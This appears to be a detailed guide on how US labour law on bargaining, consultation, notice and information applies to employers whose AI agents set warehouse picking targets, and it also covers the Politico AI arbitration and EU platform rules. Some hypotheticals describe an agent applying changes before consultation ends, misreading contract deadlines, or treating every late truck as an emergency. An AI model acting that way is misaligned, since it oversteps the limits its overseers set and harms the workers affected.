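An employer can change a contract by misreading it. In March 2026 Bloomberg Law reported a ruling against Solution One Industries, which had refused to settle several grievances because of how it read the contract's deadlines. The Board found this reading unreasonable and, because the company had applied it to multiple grievances, treated it as a change to the contract rather than a simple misinterpretation. An agent that handles grievances could easily do the same. If the contract allows ten working days and the agent counts ten calendar days,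 it will reject every grievance that arrives between the two deadlines. The company should have the union confirm how the agent reads each such term before the agent starts work, and the agent should not be able to edit any figure the contract sets.

### A clause that delegates a range

A company that wants its agent to adjust a setting without waiting can ask the union to agree in advance to a delegated range within which the agent may act alone. The following clause would do this for the picking target. It assumes that the target was 100 when the two sides last negotiated it, that Article 3 is the general management-rights clause, and that pickers who average less than 90 per cent of target receive a warning under the contract.

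> **Hourly picking target, day shift**
>
> 1. The Company may set this target anywhere from 96 to 104 items, directly or through software, and may change it as often as it wishes. The Union clearly and unmistakably waives notice of, and bargaining over, each such change. The average target over any four weeks may not exceed 100.
>
> 2. The Company may use this power only to match the pace of picking to truck departure times.
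>
> 3. For discipline, performance scores, pay and staffing levels, the target remains 100.
>
> 4. Every Monday the Company will send the Union a list of the previous week's changes, with the time, the old and new targets and the reason for each.
>
> 5. This clause, and not Article 3, governs the target. The Union also waives bargaining over the effects of changes that comply with this clause, except effects on health and safety. It waives nothing else.
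>
> 6. This clause ends on 30 June 2027 or when this Agreement expires, whichever is sooner. The target then returns to 100.

The first paragraph should satisfy the waiver test because it names the setting and the limits, and the union expressly gives up bargaining. The reference to software prevents a later argument that the union agreed only to decisions by managers. The negotiators should also keep minutes showing that they discussed an agent changing the target several times a day.

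Contract coverage creates a different danger, mainly for the union. If the agent sets the target at 108, which is outside the range, the company could still argue that Article 3 separately allows it to establish production standards. The fifth paragraph is meant to block that argument. It also addresses effects expressly, so the answer should not depend on which court hears the case.

The limit on the average stops the agent from leaving the target at 104, the top of the range, for the whole contract, which would be a permanent increase of 4 per cent. The agent has to balance busy shifts with slower ones. Over 20 shifts of equal length, it could set five at 104, ten at 98 and five at 100, for an average of 100.

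The third paragraph will probably be the hardest to negotiate. If discipline followed the agent's target, a setting of 104 would raise the warning line from 90 items an hour to 93.6, and a picker who averaged 92 would get a warning because of the agent's choice. The company may object that a target means little without consequences, but it could still use the target to decide how quickly to release orders to the floor. It can ask for discipline to follow the target as well, but the clause would have to include that explicitly, and the union could reasonably want a narrower range or more money in return.

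An expiry date lets both sides review the weekly lists before they renew the arrangement. The company's power to act alone would normally end with the contract anyway. The NLRB noted in *Endurance* that such powers outlast a contract only if the parties explicitly agree that they will, and since *Tecnocap* an employer cannot avoid this rule by citing its past practice under the clause. Naming the figure to which the target returns avoids an argument over whether the old terms included 100 or the agent's most recent figure.

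The company may not be able to impose a clause like this if talks fail. An employer can usually put its final offer into effect after a valid impasse, but in a 1996 case the Board refused to let McClatchy Newspapers do so with a proposal for discretionary merit pay. The Board reasoned that unlimited power over pay would undermine bargaining, and the D.C. Circuit enforced the relevant part of its order. Nobody knows whether the Board would treat an agent's power over targets in the same way. A narrow range with a fixed purpose would be easier to defend than an open-ended power, but a cautious company would use the range only with the union's agreement. Until the union agrees, the agent can propose a new target but should not be able to set one.

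## Whom to consult, with and without a union

A company can negotiate a delegated range only if its workers have a union, and most American workers don't have one. Before the company consults anyone about an agent's changes, it has to know who can lawfully speak for its workers.

### Who the duty covers

The Act applies to most private employers. The NLRB's *Jurisdictional Standards* puts a retailer under the Board's authority once its annual business reaches $500,000, whether or not its workers have a union. But the Act's definition of an employee excludes independent contractors, supervisors, farm workers and domestic workers. Separate statutes cover railway and airline workers and most government employees, such as the attorneys who drafted veterans' appeals.

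An agent may change the work of people in several of these categories at once. If it reroutes a fleet whose drivers are half employees and half contractors, a union can demand bargaining only for the employees. The shift manager is probably a supervisor, because she uses her own judgment to assign work and discipline people. If the agent takes over both tasks and she only passes on its decisions, she may legally stop being a supervisor, and a union could then represent her. This is an inference from the Act's definition, but a company that automates its managers' decisions should expect to face this argument.

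The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) reports that 5.9 per cent of private-sector workers, or 7.4 million people, belonged to a union in 2025, compared with 32.9 per cent in the public sector. In transportation and warehousing the figure was 13.6 per cent. These figures aren't strictly comparable with other years' because a government shutdown prevented the Bureau from collecting data for October. Unions also bargain for people who haven't joined. *Union Membership Stagnated in 2025*, from the economic think tank CEPR, reports that union contracts covered 6.8 per cent of private-sector employees. For the remaining 93 per cent, roughly, a new target set by an AI agent would not usually trigger a duty to bargain.

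### One representative for everyone

When most employees in a bargaining unit choose a union, it represents everyone in the unit, including those who voted against it. Under this arrangement, called exclusive representation, the employer may not negotiate with employees individually (direct dealing). The Supreme Court explained both rules in two 1944 cases.

The J. I. Case Company had offered one-year individual contracts to workers at its plant in Rock Island, Illinois, since 1937, and about three-quarters had signed voluntarily. When the workers elected a union, the company refused to bargain over anything in those contracts until they expired. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *J. I. Case Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1944), Justice Jackson wrote that individual contracts could not delay or limit collective bargaining, however fairly the company had obtained them. He was wary even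 of contracts that gave individuals better terms, because a company could use such favours to weaken a union and other workers might lose out as a result.

Medo Photo Supply, a New York company, recognised a union in June 1941 after 18 of the 26 employees in its shipping and receiving department chose it. Two days before talks were due to start, 12 of the 18 told the manager that all of them would leave the union if they could get raises on their own. The manager agreed to roughly what they asked for. The 18 dropped the union, and Medo then refused to bargain with it.

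The U.S. Supreme Court's *Medo Photo Supply Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1944) held that an employer's duty to bargain with a union includes "the negative duty to treat with no other". This applied even though a majority of the employees had proposed the deal themselves. Justice Rutledge dissented because he thought Medo had only tried to follow wishes its employees had freely formed and stated. The majority answered that Congress had protected collective bargaining in the public interest, so employees could not excuse their employer from it.

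### Polls and individual offers from an agent

Suppose the warehouse agent messages 50 unionised pickers and offers 50 cents more an hour to anyone who accepts a target of 108 items instead of 100. Thirty accept. The company has now dealt directly with employees over pay and workload, and under *Medo* the fact that a majority accepted doesn't excuse it. Jackson's worry about other workers also applies, because if everyone meets their target, the average rises to 104.8 and the 20 who declined start to look slow.

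Shift offers raise the same problem. An agent trying to fill a Saturday shift might offer one picker $40 extra and another $60, depending on how likely each is to refuse. The *J. I. Case* opinion allows a collective agreement to leave some matters to individual bargaining, so the union could agree to let the agent offer voluntary shifts. The union would probably want a published pay scale for them, so that the agent could not pay people less because they rarely complain.

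Polls are harder to classify. An agent that asks pickers which of two carts steers better is gathering information about equipment, but if it asks whether they would accept a target of 108 for another 50 cents, it is testing the union's bargaining position, even if it makes no offer. A company may have a good reason to ask, since union officials don't always know what the night shift thinks. It can reduce the risk by showing the union the questions first, sharing the answers and bargaining before it decides anything. The employer in the NLRB's Permanente Medical Group decision took some of these steps. It asked employees for ideas on a redesign, but told their unions that nothing was final and that it would bargain.

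An agent can still handle some complaints from individuals. The Act lets employees take a grievance to their employer without the union, provided that the outcome doesn't conflict with the contract and that the union has had a chance to be present. An agent that corrects a picker's miscounted items in a private chat may comply with the contract but deny the union that chance, so it should notify the union before settling a grievance. It should also have no power to settle one by lowering the picker's target, which would be a new term of employment.

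### Why a non-union company can't just set up a committee

A company without a union might want to consult a few pickers chosen to speak for the rest. Section 8(a)(2) makes this risky, because it forbids an employer to dominate or support a "labor organization". The Act defines that term broadly, as any committee or plan in which employees take part and which exists, even partly, to deal with employers over grievances, pay, hours or conditions of work.

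Congress wrote the ban in 1935 to get rid of company unions, committees that appeared to represent workers but answered to management. These committees made it harder for workers to choose their own representatives. A manager at Greyhound, the bus company, had recommended picking committee members "who will work for the interest of the company". In 1947 the House voted to let non-union employers form committees to discuss wages and hours, but the final law left that provision out.

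The NLRB's *Electromation, Inc.* (1992) shows how an employer can break the rule without trying to keep a union out. Electromation, an electrical parts maker with about 200 employees, was losing money in late 1988, so it cut its attendance bonus and replaced the next year's raise with a lump sum. Sixty-eight employees signed a petition against the new attendance policy. The president concluded that management making more decisions alone would not solve the problem and that employees should help find solutions.

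He proposed five "action committees", on absenteeism, smoking, communication, pay progression and the attendance bonus. Each was to have one or two managers and six employees, who signed up on posted sheets. The company wrote the committees' goals, limited each employee to one committee and paid members for their time. It expected members to gather ideas from colleagues. The company's controller thought the bonus committee's first proposal was too expensive but the second was affordable. The committee never presented the second proposal to the president, because the Teamsters union asked the company for recognition in February 1989 and management withdrew from the meetings.

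The Board found that the committees were a labour organisation and that the company had dominated them. Their purpose was to reach solutions through employee proposals and management responses, which is what "dealing with" means. The company didn't know about the union campaign when it set them up, but the Board said the violation did not require an anti-union motive.

A more recent case involved performance metrics, which an AI agent might well adjust. T-Mobile picked customer service staff from its 17 call centres to serve on a body called T-Voice. Members collected colleagues' complaints, entered them in a database for managers to answer, and made suggestions of their own. At a 2015 meeting, they proposed dropping the highest and lowest scores from customer satisfaction surveys and excluding calls shorter than 45 seconds from another measure.

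T-Mobile argued that T-Voice was not a labour organisation because its members made proposals individually and never adopted them as a group. The National Labor Relations Board accepted this in 2019 but changed its mind in 2022, after a court sent the case back. The D.C. Circuit upheld the second decision by two votes to one in *T-Mobile USA, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2024). The court found it enough that members made proposals while representing their colleagues and that managers considered those proposals. The company had to disband T-Voice. A warehouse would have much the same problem if it chose a panel of pickers, asked them to comment on its agent's scoring formula, and then negotiated changes with them.

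### Committees that make the decisions

Employers can avoid the ban by giving a committee more power. Crown Cork & Seal made aluminium cans in Sugar Land, Texas, with about 150 employees and no union. Four production teams, each with 32 workers and one manager, made decisions by consensus. They could stop the production line, excuse absences, choose who received training and impose discipline short of suspension. They could also call a customer and turn back a delivery if they suspected it contained scratched cans.

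Three higher committees covered plant policies, pay for new skills, and safety. They mostly made recommendations, but the plant manager almost never overruled them. When the policy committee recommended suspending a worker and the management team wanted to fire him, the plant manager chose suspension.

In *Crown Cork & Seal Co* (2001), the NLRB decided that all seven employee committees were lawful because, within their delegated powers, they "are management". Its General Counsel had argued that the committees were "dealing with" the employer when they sent recommendations up for approval. The Board replied that supervisors in ordinary factories also send recommendations to their bosses.

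The distinction is hard to apply to a new committee. Crown Cork's management once returned a layoff plan to the policy committee because the plan gave weight to seniority, and the final version did not use seniority as a separate factor. That exchange looks somewhat like the dealing in a 1995 case about Keeler Brass, where a grievance committee and the company went back and forth over a dismissal. But Crown Cork could point to years in which managers had nearly always accepted its committees' recommendations. A company starting a committee to oversee its AI agent has no such history, so it should give the committee final authority over something specific.

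Suppose 40 pickers work 7.5-hour shifts and the warehouse has to ship 30,000 items a shift, so they must average 100 items an hour each. The company could let the team choose between keeping that pace and using a fixed budget to hire five temporary workers, which would lower the average to about 89. The agent would apply the team's choice. If a manager could reject that choice and ask for a different proposal, the arrangement would start to resemble Electromation's.

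### What a non-union employer can do

The table compares four ways of hearing from workers that can be lawful without a union.

| Method | Why it can be lawful | What workers lose compared with bargaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual comment | Each worker speaks only for himself or herself | Nobody can trade one term for another on behalf of the group |
| Suggestion scheme or survey | It gathers information without a back-and-forth over proposals | The company chooses the questions and need not answer |
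| Committee with power to decide | It does managerial work | The company sets the limits of its power and can withdraw it |
| Independent review | Outsiders conduct it, or a staff panel decides complaints itself | The reviewer can reject a bad change but has no power to negotiate pay in return |

None of these methods requires the company to delay a change until agreement or impasse. A picker who comments individually also has to put her name to any criticism of the target, which goes to the people who judge her work. Anonymous comments would help. The Act also protects employees who act together without a union, so the company may not punish pickers for a petition like the one at Electromation.

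For a higher picking target, the best choice is probably to combine individual comment with independent review. The company could publish the proposed target of 108 and the agent's reasons, invite comments from every picker, and have an outside ergonomist test the new pace. A manager would answer the main objections before the agent applied the change. This comes close to consultation, but it lacks representatives who can compare answers and press for better ones.

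The company could have an agent collect the comments too. If the agent only summarises them for a manager, it works like a suggestion box, which the Board in *Electromation* said was not "dealing". If it turns them into proposals on the pickers' behalf and exchanges offers with management, it begins to look like an employee representation plan that the company owns. Nobody has tested this, and a cautious company would limit the agent to summaries.

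Workers can also form a group themselves. The Board doesn't find employer domination where employees decide how their organisation is set up and run, so the company could listen to such a group. But it cannot finance the group, and it can recognise the group as everyone's representative only if a majority of employees support it.

### Proposals to widen the right

Critics of Section 8(a)(2) want employers to have more freedom to consult. Business groups told the Board in *Electromation* that American companies needed employee committees to compete abroad, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a similar case in 1993. They have a point, since the law can leave a well-meaning non-union company with fewer ways to consult than it would like. A European-style works council would probably be unlawful if an American company created it for its staff. But simply repealing the ban would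 let a company choose the people who approve its agent's targets, as Greyhound's manager hoped to do with his committee.

Union supporters would extend bargaining instead. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders, Economic Policy Institute, November 2026) argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs but need unions to win protections. It recommends bills such as the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form a union.

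Under sectoral bargaining, unions and employers negotiate minimum terms for a whole industry, which can also cover companies without a union. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* (2026) argues that higher union membership is sometimes not enough to protect workers and that sectoral bargaining can help. Sectoral bargaining would be a large change for the United States. In *J. I. Case*, Jackson contrasted American practice with that of some European countries, where a government department could turn a collective agreement into a binding regulation.

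Employers could reasonably object that warehouses differ too much for industry-wide targets. Pickers might pick 300 items an hour in a warehouse where robots bring them the shelves, but 100 in one where they walk the aisles. Renegotiating industry terms would also be slow, and non-union companies would have to follow rules written largely by competitors and by unions that few of their workers had joined.

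The objection that warehouses differ is strong against a single industry-wide target but weaker against rules of procedure. An industry agreement could require a week's notice before any target rises, or forbid discipline based on a formula that workers can't see, and both rules would suit either warehouse. Each company would still need someone on site to hear objections to a particular change. A few states already require employers to give warehouse workers notice of their quotas, whether or not the workers have a union.

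## Giving notice, sharing information and reaching a decision

Once a company knows whom to consult, it has to tell them about a proposed change while their answer can still affect the decision. Suppose the warehouse agent forecasts a busy December and proposes raising the picking target from 100 items an hour to 108 for four weeks. The company should notify the union, share the evidence for the proposal, discuss alternatives and reach a decision before letting the agent change the target.

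### When notice is too late

The Act sets no general minimum notice period for a change like this. The Board considers all the circumstances and mainly asks whether the union still had a real chance to bargain or faced a fait accompli, a decision it could no longer influence.

An employer may not announce a final decision on a subject it must bargain over, according to a footnote to the judge's ruling in the NLRB's *ArtCenter College of Design and California Federation of Teachers, AFL–CIO* (2026). If it must bargain only over a decision's effects, it may announce the decision as final but must leave time to discuss how it will affect workers. The warehouse could therefore announce that it had dropped a customer, but it would have to present the new picking target as a proposal.

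At ArtCenter, an art and design college in Pasadena, California, some teachers were also faculty directors. They did administrative work in return for a lighter teaching load and a stipend of $10,000 to $45,000 a year. On 5 June 2023 the college told the union that from mid-July it would create new managerial posts, associate and assistant chairs, to take over this work. Directors who became chairs would leave the bargaining unit, and the others would lose their title and the pay that went with it.

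The union asked the college to wait. The college refused, but offered to bargain over the effects in late July, when it expected to know what they were. The union replied 19 days later, asking to bargain over the plan itself. A week before the two sides met on 1 August, the college sent a list of the 47 teachers whose work would change. The union proposed that the new chairs join the bargaining unit and that nobody lose pay. The college rejected most of these proposals, gave its reasons, and offered chairs an easier way back to teaching. On 28 August the union wrote that bargaining over effects alone was "unacceptable". The union made no proposals at the last meeting, in October, and did not accept the college's later offers to continue.

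In November 2025 Judge Andrew Gollin ruled that the college had met its duty. A three-member Board that included David Prouty agreed unanimously in July 2026. The union had argued that the college was already offering the new posts when bargaining began. Gollin answered that stipends and teaching loads were still open to negotiation. The Board added that no new post took effect before 20 August, and that some directors kept their stipends until after the October meeting.

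The college had given six weeks' notice, and Gollin listed cases from 1966 to 1990 in which the Board had accepted less, including ten days for a change to premium payments, less than a week for a scheduling change at a bank and four and a half days for layoffs. An employer shouldn't treat these periods as safe, because Gollin cited them in a case about effects alone and each depended on its facts. Even long notice isn't enough if the employer has already made up its mind on a bargainable subject, as the Phoenix warehouse had with its engineered quotas.

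An agent can put a proposal into effect before consultation ends, even if no one intends it to. Suppose it tells the union on Wednesday about a plan to raise a target from 100 to 108, and loads the new figure into Monday's schedule. Unless a manager steps in, the target will rise while the two sides are still talking. The company should set up the system so that the target stays at 100 until a person releases the change.

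The agent's other decisions can also affect the negotiations. Fifty pickers working 7.5 hours each collect 37,500 items at the old target of 100 an hour and 40,500 at the new target of 108. To collect the extra 3,000 items at the old pace, the warehouse would need four temporary workers. If the agent cancels their booking on the assumption that the target will rise, the company will need the higher target to collect all 40,500 items while the union is still negotiating over it.

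### The Politico arbitration

A contract can replace the Board's flexible standard with a fixed notice period. Journalists at Politico and E&E News ratified their first union contract in 2024. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the contract required 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduced AI tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. It also required AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

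The dispute was about two products. Live Summaries put AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on Politico's homepage. The Capitol AI Report-Builder produced 500-word reports for Politico Pro subscribers, with headlines and citations to the journalists' work. The union filed its first grievances in August 2024, before the debate, and later went to arbitration.

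Politico's management argued at the hearing that these AI tools were experiments and not subject to its normal editorial standards. According to *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025), deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz testified that Report-Builder was "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff did not review its output. He also said he would not publish some of its error-filled reports as articles.

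The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. According to NewsGuild, whose members won the case, he found that the company had given neither the notice nor the chance to bargain that the contract required for either product. NewsGuild says he also found that the summaries went out without human editing, that their factual errors stayed uncorrected, and that the reports contained "glaring errors". Ponsford (2025) reported in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* that Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief told staff they respected the decision and would honour the contract, but that the company had to adapt quickly.

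The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy. In May 2026 Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *VICTORY*. The company had skipped a two-month notice period, and reaching the agreement took 21 months from the first grievances.

Schatz's argument has some force, because a company may want to try a tool on a small scale before it knows whether there is anything to bargain over, and 60 days is a long wait for a one-week test. But this contract made notice depend on a tool's effect on jobs, and readers saw the results of both experiments. NewsGuild's announcement doesn't explain how the arbitrator decided that the tools affected job duties, so the award gives other companies limited guidance on what they may test without notice. A warehouse that wants to run trials should first agree on terms, such as limiting trials to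 two weeks, including only volunteers and not using the results to discipline workers.

### Notice periods in AI clauses

Sixty days is only one model. Allwork.Space's *Union Contracts Emerge as One of Workers' Strongest AI Protections* (2026) reports that NewsGuild had roughly 85 to 90 contracts with language on AI by July 2026. Many contracts provide for a joint committee, according to NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*. Technology workers at the New York Times won such a committee after an eight-day strike. Columbia Journalism Review's *In a Volatile Landscape for AI and Labor Rights* covers the ABC News contract, which combines advance notice with regular meetings.

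| Contract | Notice | What the union can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politico | 60 days before introducing AI tools that materially affect duties or could lead to layoffs | Bargain in good faith |
| ZeniMax, a Microsoft games company | Before introducing new AI systems | Negotiate |
| ABC News | In advance | Bargain over the impact and meet twice a year |
| New York Times technology staff | Committee meetings up to twice a year, if the union asks | Discuss the potential impact of generative AI |

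A fixed notice period is easier to enforce than "in advance", because people can dispute how far in advance that means. But a fixed period can be too long for a small change and too short for a large one. Nieman Lab reported that an earlier clause at FT Specialist, part of the Financial Times, instead required the company to discuss new technology with the union beforehand and allowed the union to "bargain expeditiously" over its effects.

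All the clauses except the committee clause take effect when a company introduces a tool, which is a weakness if the tool is an agent. They would cover the installation of the warehouse agent, but the company could argue that they did not cover a new target six months later. An arbitrator might read the clause as narrowly as Richard Horn read one at the transport company Transdev in 2025. That contract required ten days' notice of new policies or procedures, and Bloomberg Law reported that Horn ruled it did not apply to a new supervisor's job because a job was neither. A clause on agents should therefore name the later changes that require notice, including changes to targets, scoring weights and objectives.

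Some employers have resisted unions' proposed wording on AI. Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the university rejected a union's proposal. The memo would let the university use AI "in its sole discretion" and let the union raise concerns at a committee. In Ontario, a union for 14,000 hospital workers asked an arbitration board to require notice whenever hospitals anticipated using AI. The board refused in August 2026 because it thought the existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover AI, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). The hospitals would now find it hard to argue that AI falls outside that article, which helps the union.

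Unions also want to know how the systems work. Lisa Kresge of the UC Berkeley Labor Center has compiled an inventory of technology provisions from a review of more than 500 contracts. In Technically's *Automation Meets Arbitration*, she says that newer provisions are more specific and often concern process, including access to such information.

### Information about the agent

The duty to bargain already gives a union a right to much of this information. In *NLRB v. Truitt Manufacturing* (1956), a company told its union that a raise of more than two and a half cents an hour would put it out of business, then refused to show evidence. The Supreme Court held that this refusal could support a finding of bad faith. By the same reasoning, if the warehouse says it will miss its trucks with a target of 100, it should be ready to show the union the forecast.

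A union's right to information continues after it signs a contract with the employer. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *NLRB v. Acme Industrial Co* (1967), a union had noticed machinery leaving a plant and asked where it was going and why. The company refused to answer. The Court upheld the Board's order to supply the information, even though the contract required disputes over its meaning to go to an arbitrator. A union needs facts to decide whether a grievance is worth pursuing, and it would need them for the same reason if its members' scores dropped after an AI agent changed the scoring weights.

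The limits come from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Detroit Edison Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1979). The company, an electric utility, had used aptitude tests to fill jobs at a power plant. None of the plant employees who applied scored high enough, so the company chose people from outside their bargaining unit. To pursue a grievance, the union asked for the test questions, the answer sheets and each applicant's score. The company feared that leaked questions would ruin the tests, and it had promised applicants that their scores would be confidential. It offered to give the questions to a psychologist chosen by the union and to release the scores of anyone who consented.

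The Board ordered the company to give the tests, answer sheets and scores directly to the union. The Supreme Court rejected this because the order did too little to protect the tests, and because the company could reasonably ask for consent before disclosing scores that might embarrass people. The Sixth Circuit's *National Labor Relations Board v. The Detroit Edison Company* (1979) then denied enforcement only to the parts of the order that required direct delivery of the tests and answer sheets and unconditional release of the scores.

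Detroit Edison's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the company had already given the union two validation studies, 146 sample questions and an explanation of how it weighted the tests. The dissenters objected to making the union go through a psychologist, since the expense might discourage it from asking for information at all. Their concern was reasonable, and a company that insists on sharing information about its AI agent through an expert should offer to pay for the expert.

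These cases suggest that some parts of an agent should be disclosed more readily than others. The company has a weak case for hiding the objective, because a union can't assess a target without knowing whether the agent is trying to save money or to meet truck times. Secrecy is also hard to justify for the weights in a performance score. Aptitude questions lose their value if applicants see them in advance, but pickers are supposed to know what counts as good work. The risk that workers would game the system is a better reason to withhold a test for fraudulent scans than to hide how much speed counts.

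The company should share any simulation it relies on, with the assumptions and the alternatives it tested. A forecast that pickers can reach 108 may assume that nobody stops to fetch a new cart. Results for individual pickers raise the privacy problem from *Detroit Edison*, so the company can start with figures for each shift and remove the names. However, removing names may not hide who is who in a group of three.

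A supplier may claim that its software is a trade secret. That could justify protecting the source code, but not withholding everything the code produces. The union could choose an expert to inspect the system under a confidentiality agreement, or submit cases for the company to run through the agent. Before installing the system, the company should ensure that its contract with the supplier allows these checks, because otherwise it may be required to give the union information it cannot get.

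The union has obligations too. In *Detroit Edison Co. v. Nat'l Labor Relations Bd* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a union's "bare assertion" that it needs information does not automatically oblige an employer to supply everything in the form requested. An employer could easily resist a request for all the agent's logs since January, but would find it much harder to refuse a request for the December forecast so that the union can check whether four temporary workers would be enough.

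### What a notice should contain

A good notice includes the information the union would obviously ask for. The Anchorage hotel gave vague answers about its showers for months, and then could not blame the union for failing to request bargaining. Under the model clause published by ISEA (2026), the Iowa teachers' union, a committee evaluates new technology for reliability, safety, privacy, cost and effects on the workforce, among other things. The clause leaves the number of days' notice blank for each workplace to fill in.

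The following notice is for the December target. It uses the earlier figures for a group of 50 pickers.

| What to include | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The proposal and the last consulted setting | Raise the day-shift picking target from 100 items an hour to 108, for four weeks |
| Who proposed it and who will decide | The floor agent proposed it; the warehouse manager will decide |
| Reason and evidence | Forecast of 3,000 more items a shift, with the data and the forecast's past errors |
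| Effect on workers | 36 more minutes of work per shift at the old pace; the warning line rises from 90 to 97.2, which 11 pickers now miss instead of three |
| Alternatives | Four temporary workers, 30 hours of overtime per shift or later trucks, with the cost of each |
| Commitments already made | None; the temporary workers' booking remains open |
| How to respond | Two meeting dates and a contact for information requests |
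| What happens meanwhile | The target stays at 100, and silence does not release the change |

The agent could draft most of this, but a manager should check and sign it. The manager also needs the authority to change the proposal, because someone who can only repeat the agent's reasons can't bargain.

### Discussion, impasse and the decision

The union might accept part of the proposal. With two temporary workers and a target of 104, the warehouse would have 52 pickers and could collect 40,560 items a shift, slightly more than it needs. The agent can test offers like this in minutes, which avoids waiting a week for an analyst. But the company shouldn't let it issue a new proposal whenever the forecast changes, because the two sides need a fixed version to discuss. If the company makes the proposal materially harsher, it should give fresh notice.

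The company can act in good faith without accepting the compromise. ArtCenter rejected most of the union's proposals and still met its duty, but it answered them and kept offering to talk. If the two sides still disagree, a company that has to bargain must wait for a genuine impasse before making the change.

An agent cannot establish an impasse by counting days. In its 1967 Taft Broadcasting decision, the Board listed the factors it considers, including the parties' good faith, the length of the talks, the importance of the disagreement and whether both sides understood they were deadlocked. If the company said nothing for ten days and the change was then released automatically, none of these factors would support an impasse. A serious new offer from either side can end an impasse, so a manager should check for new offers before releasing the change.

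The Board explained in *Bottom Line Enterprises* (1991) that when the parties are negotiating a whole contract, deadlock on one subject generally doesn't allow the company to impose its change. A company can't cut off talks on pay and shifts to impose its December target. If a contract is already in force and doesn't fix the target or let the company set it alone, the parties can bargain over the target by itself.

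Effects bargaining can follow a looser timetable. In *ArtCenter*, the NLRB judge relied on a case in which Berklee College of Music had begun cancelling courses with fewer than five students. The Board thought the union could still bargain because most of the effects would come in later semesters. The same approach could suit a warehouse that moves its shelves one aisle at a time over three months and discusses the workload between stages, but not one that raises its picking target, because a higher target affects everyone from the first hour.

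Once the manager decides, the union should get a written answer to its main objections. The company should then enter the agreed figure and its end date in the system, so that the target returns to 100 after four weeks even if the agent would otherwise keep it at 104. The baseline record should show the new consultation date.

### An emergency route

The exception for economic emergencies is narrow. In *RBE Electronics* (1995), the Board described two degrees of emergency. An unforeseen event with a major economic effect can excuse an employer from bargaining beforehand if it has to act immediately. When the need is less extreme, the employer must still give notice and bargain over the particular change, but it doesn't have to wait until bargaining over the rest of the contract is finished. It must show that it needed to act promptly because of an external event that was beyond its control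 or not reasonably foreseeable. Losing a large customer or running short of supplies does not normally excuse an employer from bargaining altogether.

In 2005 the printing company Port Printing laid off workers when officials ordered an evacuation of Lake Charles, Louisiana, because of a hurricane. The National Labor Relations Board later excused the company from bargaining over the decision to lay them off, but not over the effects of the layoffs. The emergency also did not entitle the company to have people outside the bargaining unit do the work after the storm.

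A warehouse can give its agent an emergency route based on these limits. If a burst pipe floods two aisles at two in the morning, the agent could close them, send pickers elsewhere and suspend warnings for missed targets until the shift ends. It should not be able to raise anyone's target, cut pay or introduce a new ground for discipline. It also should not decide alone what counts as an emergency, because an agent told to meet truck times could classify every late truck as one. The company can limit the route to a written list of outside events, such as floods, fires and power cuts, and have the night manager confirm each use.

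The agent should message the manager and the union's representative as soon as it acts, stating what happened, what it changed and when the change will end. At the end of the shift, the work rules should return to the last settings the union was consulted on. The flooded aisles should stay closed until someone checks them, so the system has to keep safety closures separate from work rules. Only a person should be able to extend the emergency rules, and for one more shift at most. If the company expects to need them for longer, it should open talks with the union.

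The company should negotiate this route with the union in advance, since even a helpful change such as suspending warnings can require bargaining. The two sides could also agree to review the list whenever the agent uses the route more than twice in a month. If the same pipe keeps bursting, the company can foresee the next flood and would have trouble calling it an emergency.

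## Consultation rules in Europe and notice rules in US states

Congress had human managers in mind when it wrote the duty to bargain, so applying it to an AI agent takes a lot of inference. Several newer laws deal directly with automated systems or work quotas and state when an employer must inform or consult people about a change. Many of them also protect workers who have no union.

### Europe's rules for platforms

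The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that use automated systems to organise paid work for customers who order it through an app or website. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The directive would cover an agent that assigns orders to a food-delivery company's couriers, but not one that raises the target for pickers employed by a warehouse, because the warehouse isn't a platform. The rules would still apply if a manager approved each decision, because they cover systems that "take or support" decisions about workers.

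The directive has separate triggers for notice and consultation. A platform must give notice before any change affecting working conditions, the organisation of work or the monitoring of performance, even if the change isn't substantial. Workers receive a concise account of the systems that directly affect them, and their representatives receive a detailed account of all the systems. Both accounts must include the main parameters a decision-making system uses and their relative importance. If an agent raised the weight of lateness in a courier's score from 20 per cent to 30, the platform would have to tell couriers before the new weight applied.

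The platform must consult workers' representatives over decisions likely to introduce an automated system or make "substantial changes" in its use. The directive takes its definition of consultation from a 2002 EU directive on informing and consulting employees, which requires dialogue and an exchange of views. The 2002 directive also applies to ordinary employers above a certain size, including many warehouses. When they plan substantial changes to the organisation of work, they must consult with a view to reaching agreement, but they still make the decision.

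Neither directive sets a numerical threshold for "substantial", but the newer one refers to changes in a system's *use*, which can cover more than changes to its software. Suppose a platform estimates delivery times to tell customers when their orders will arrive, then starts ranking couriers by how often they beat the estimates. The estimates are the same, but the platform now also uses them to rank workers. A similar change in use would have turned the Postal Service's repair times into work standards.

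The phrase "likely to lead to" could also require consultation earlier. A platform that allows an agent to rewrite its scoring formula has arguably made the relevant decision when it grants that permission, even if the first rewrite comes months later. No court ruling yet supports this reading, but it is the safer one for a company to follow because the agent may make later changes too quickly to hold a meeting about each one.

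Representatives can get help from an expert of their choice when they need it to understand the system. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert if the cost is proportionate. If the workers have no representatives, the platform must tell them about the same decisions directly and in writing, but it doesn't have to consult them. Representatives of genuinely self-employed couriers get the notice but not the consultation.

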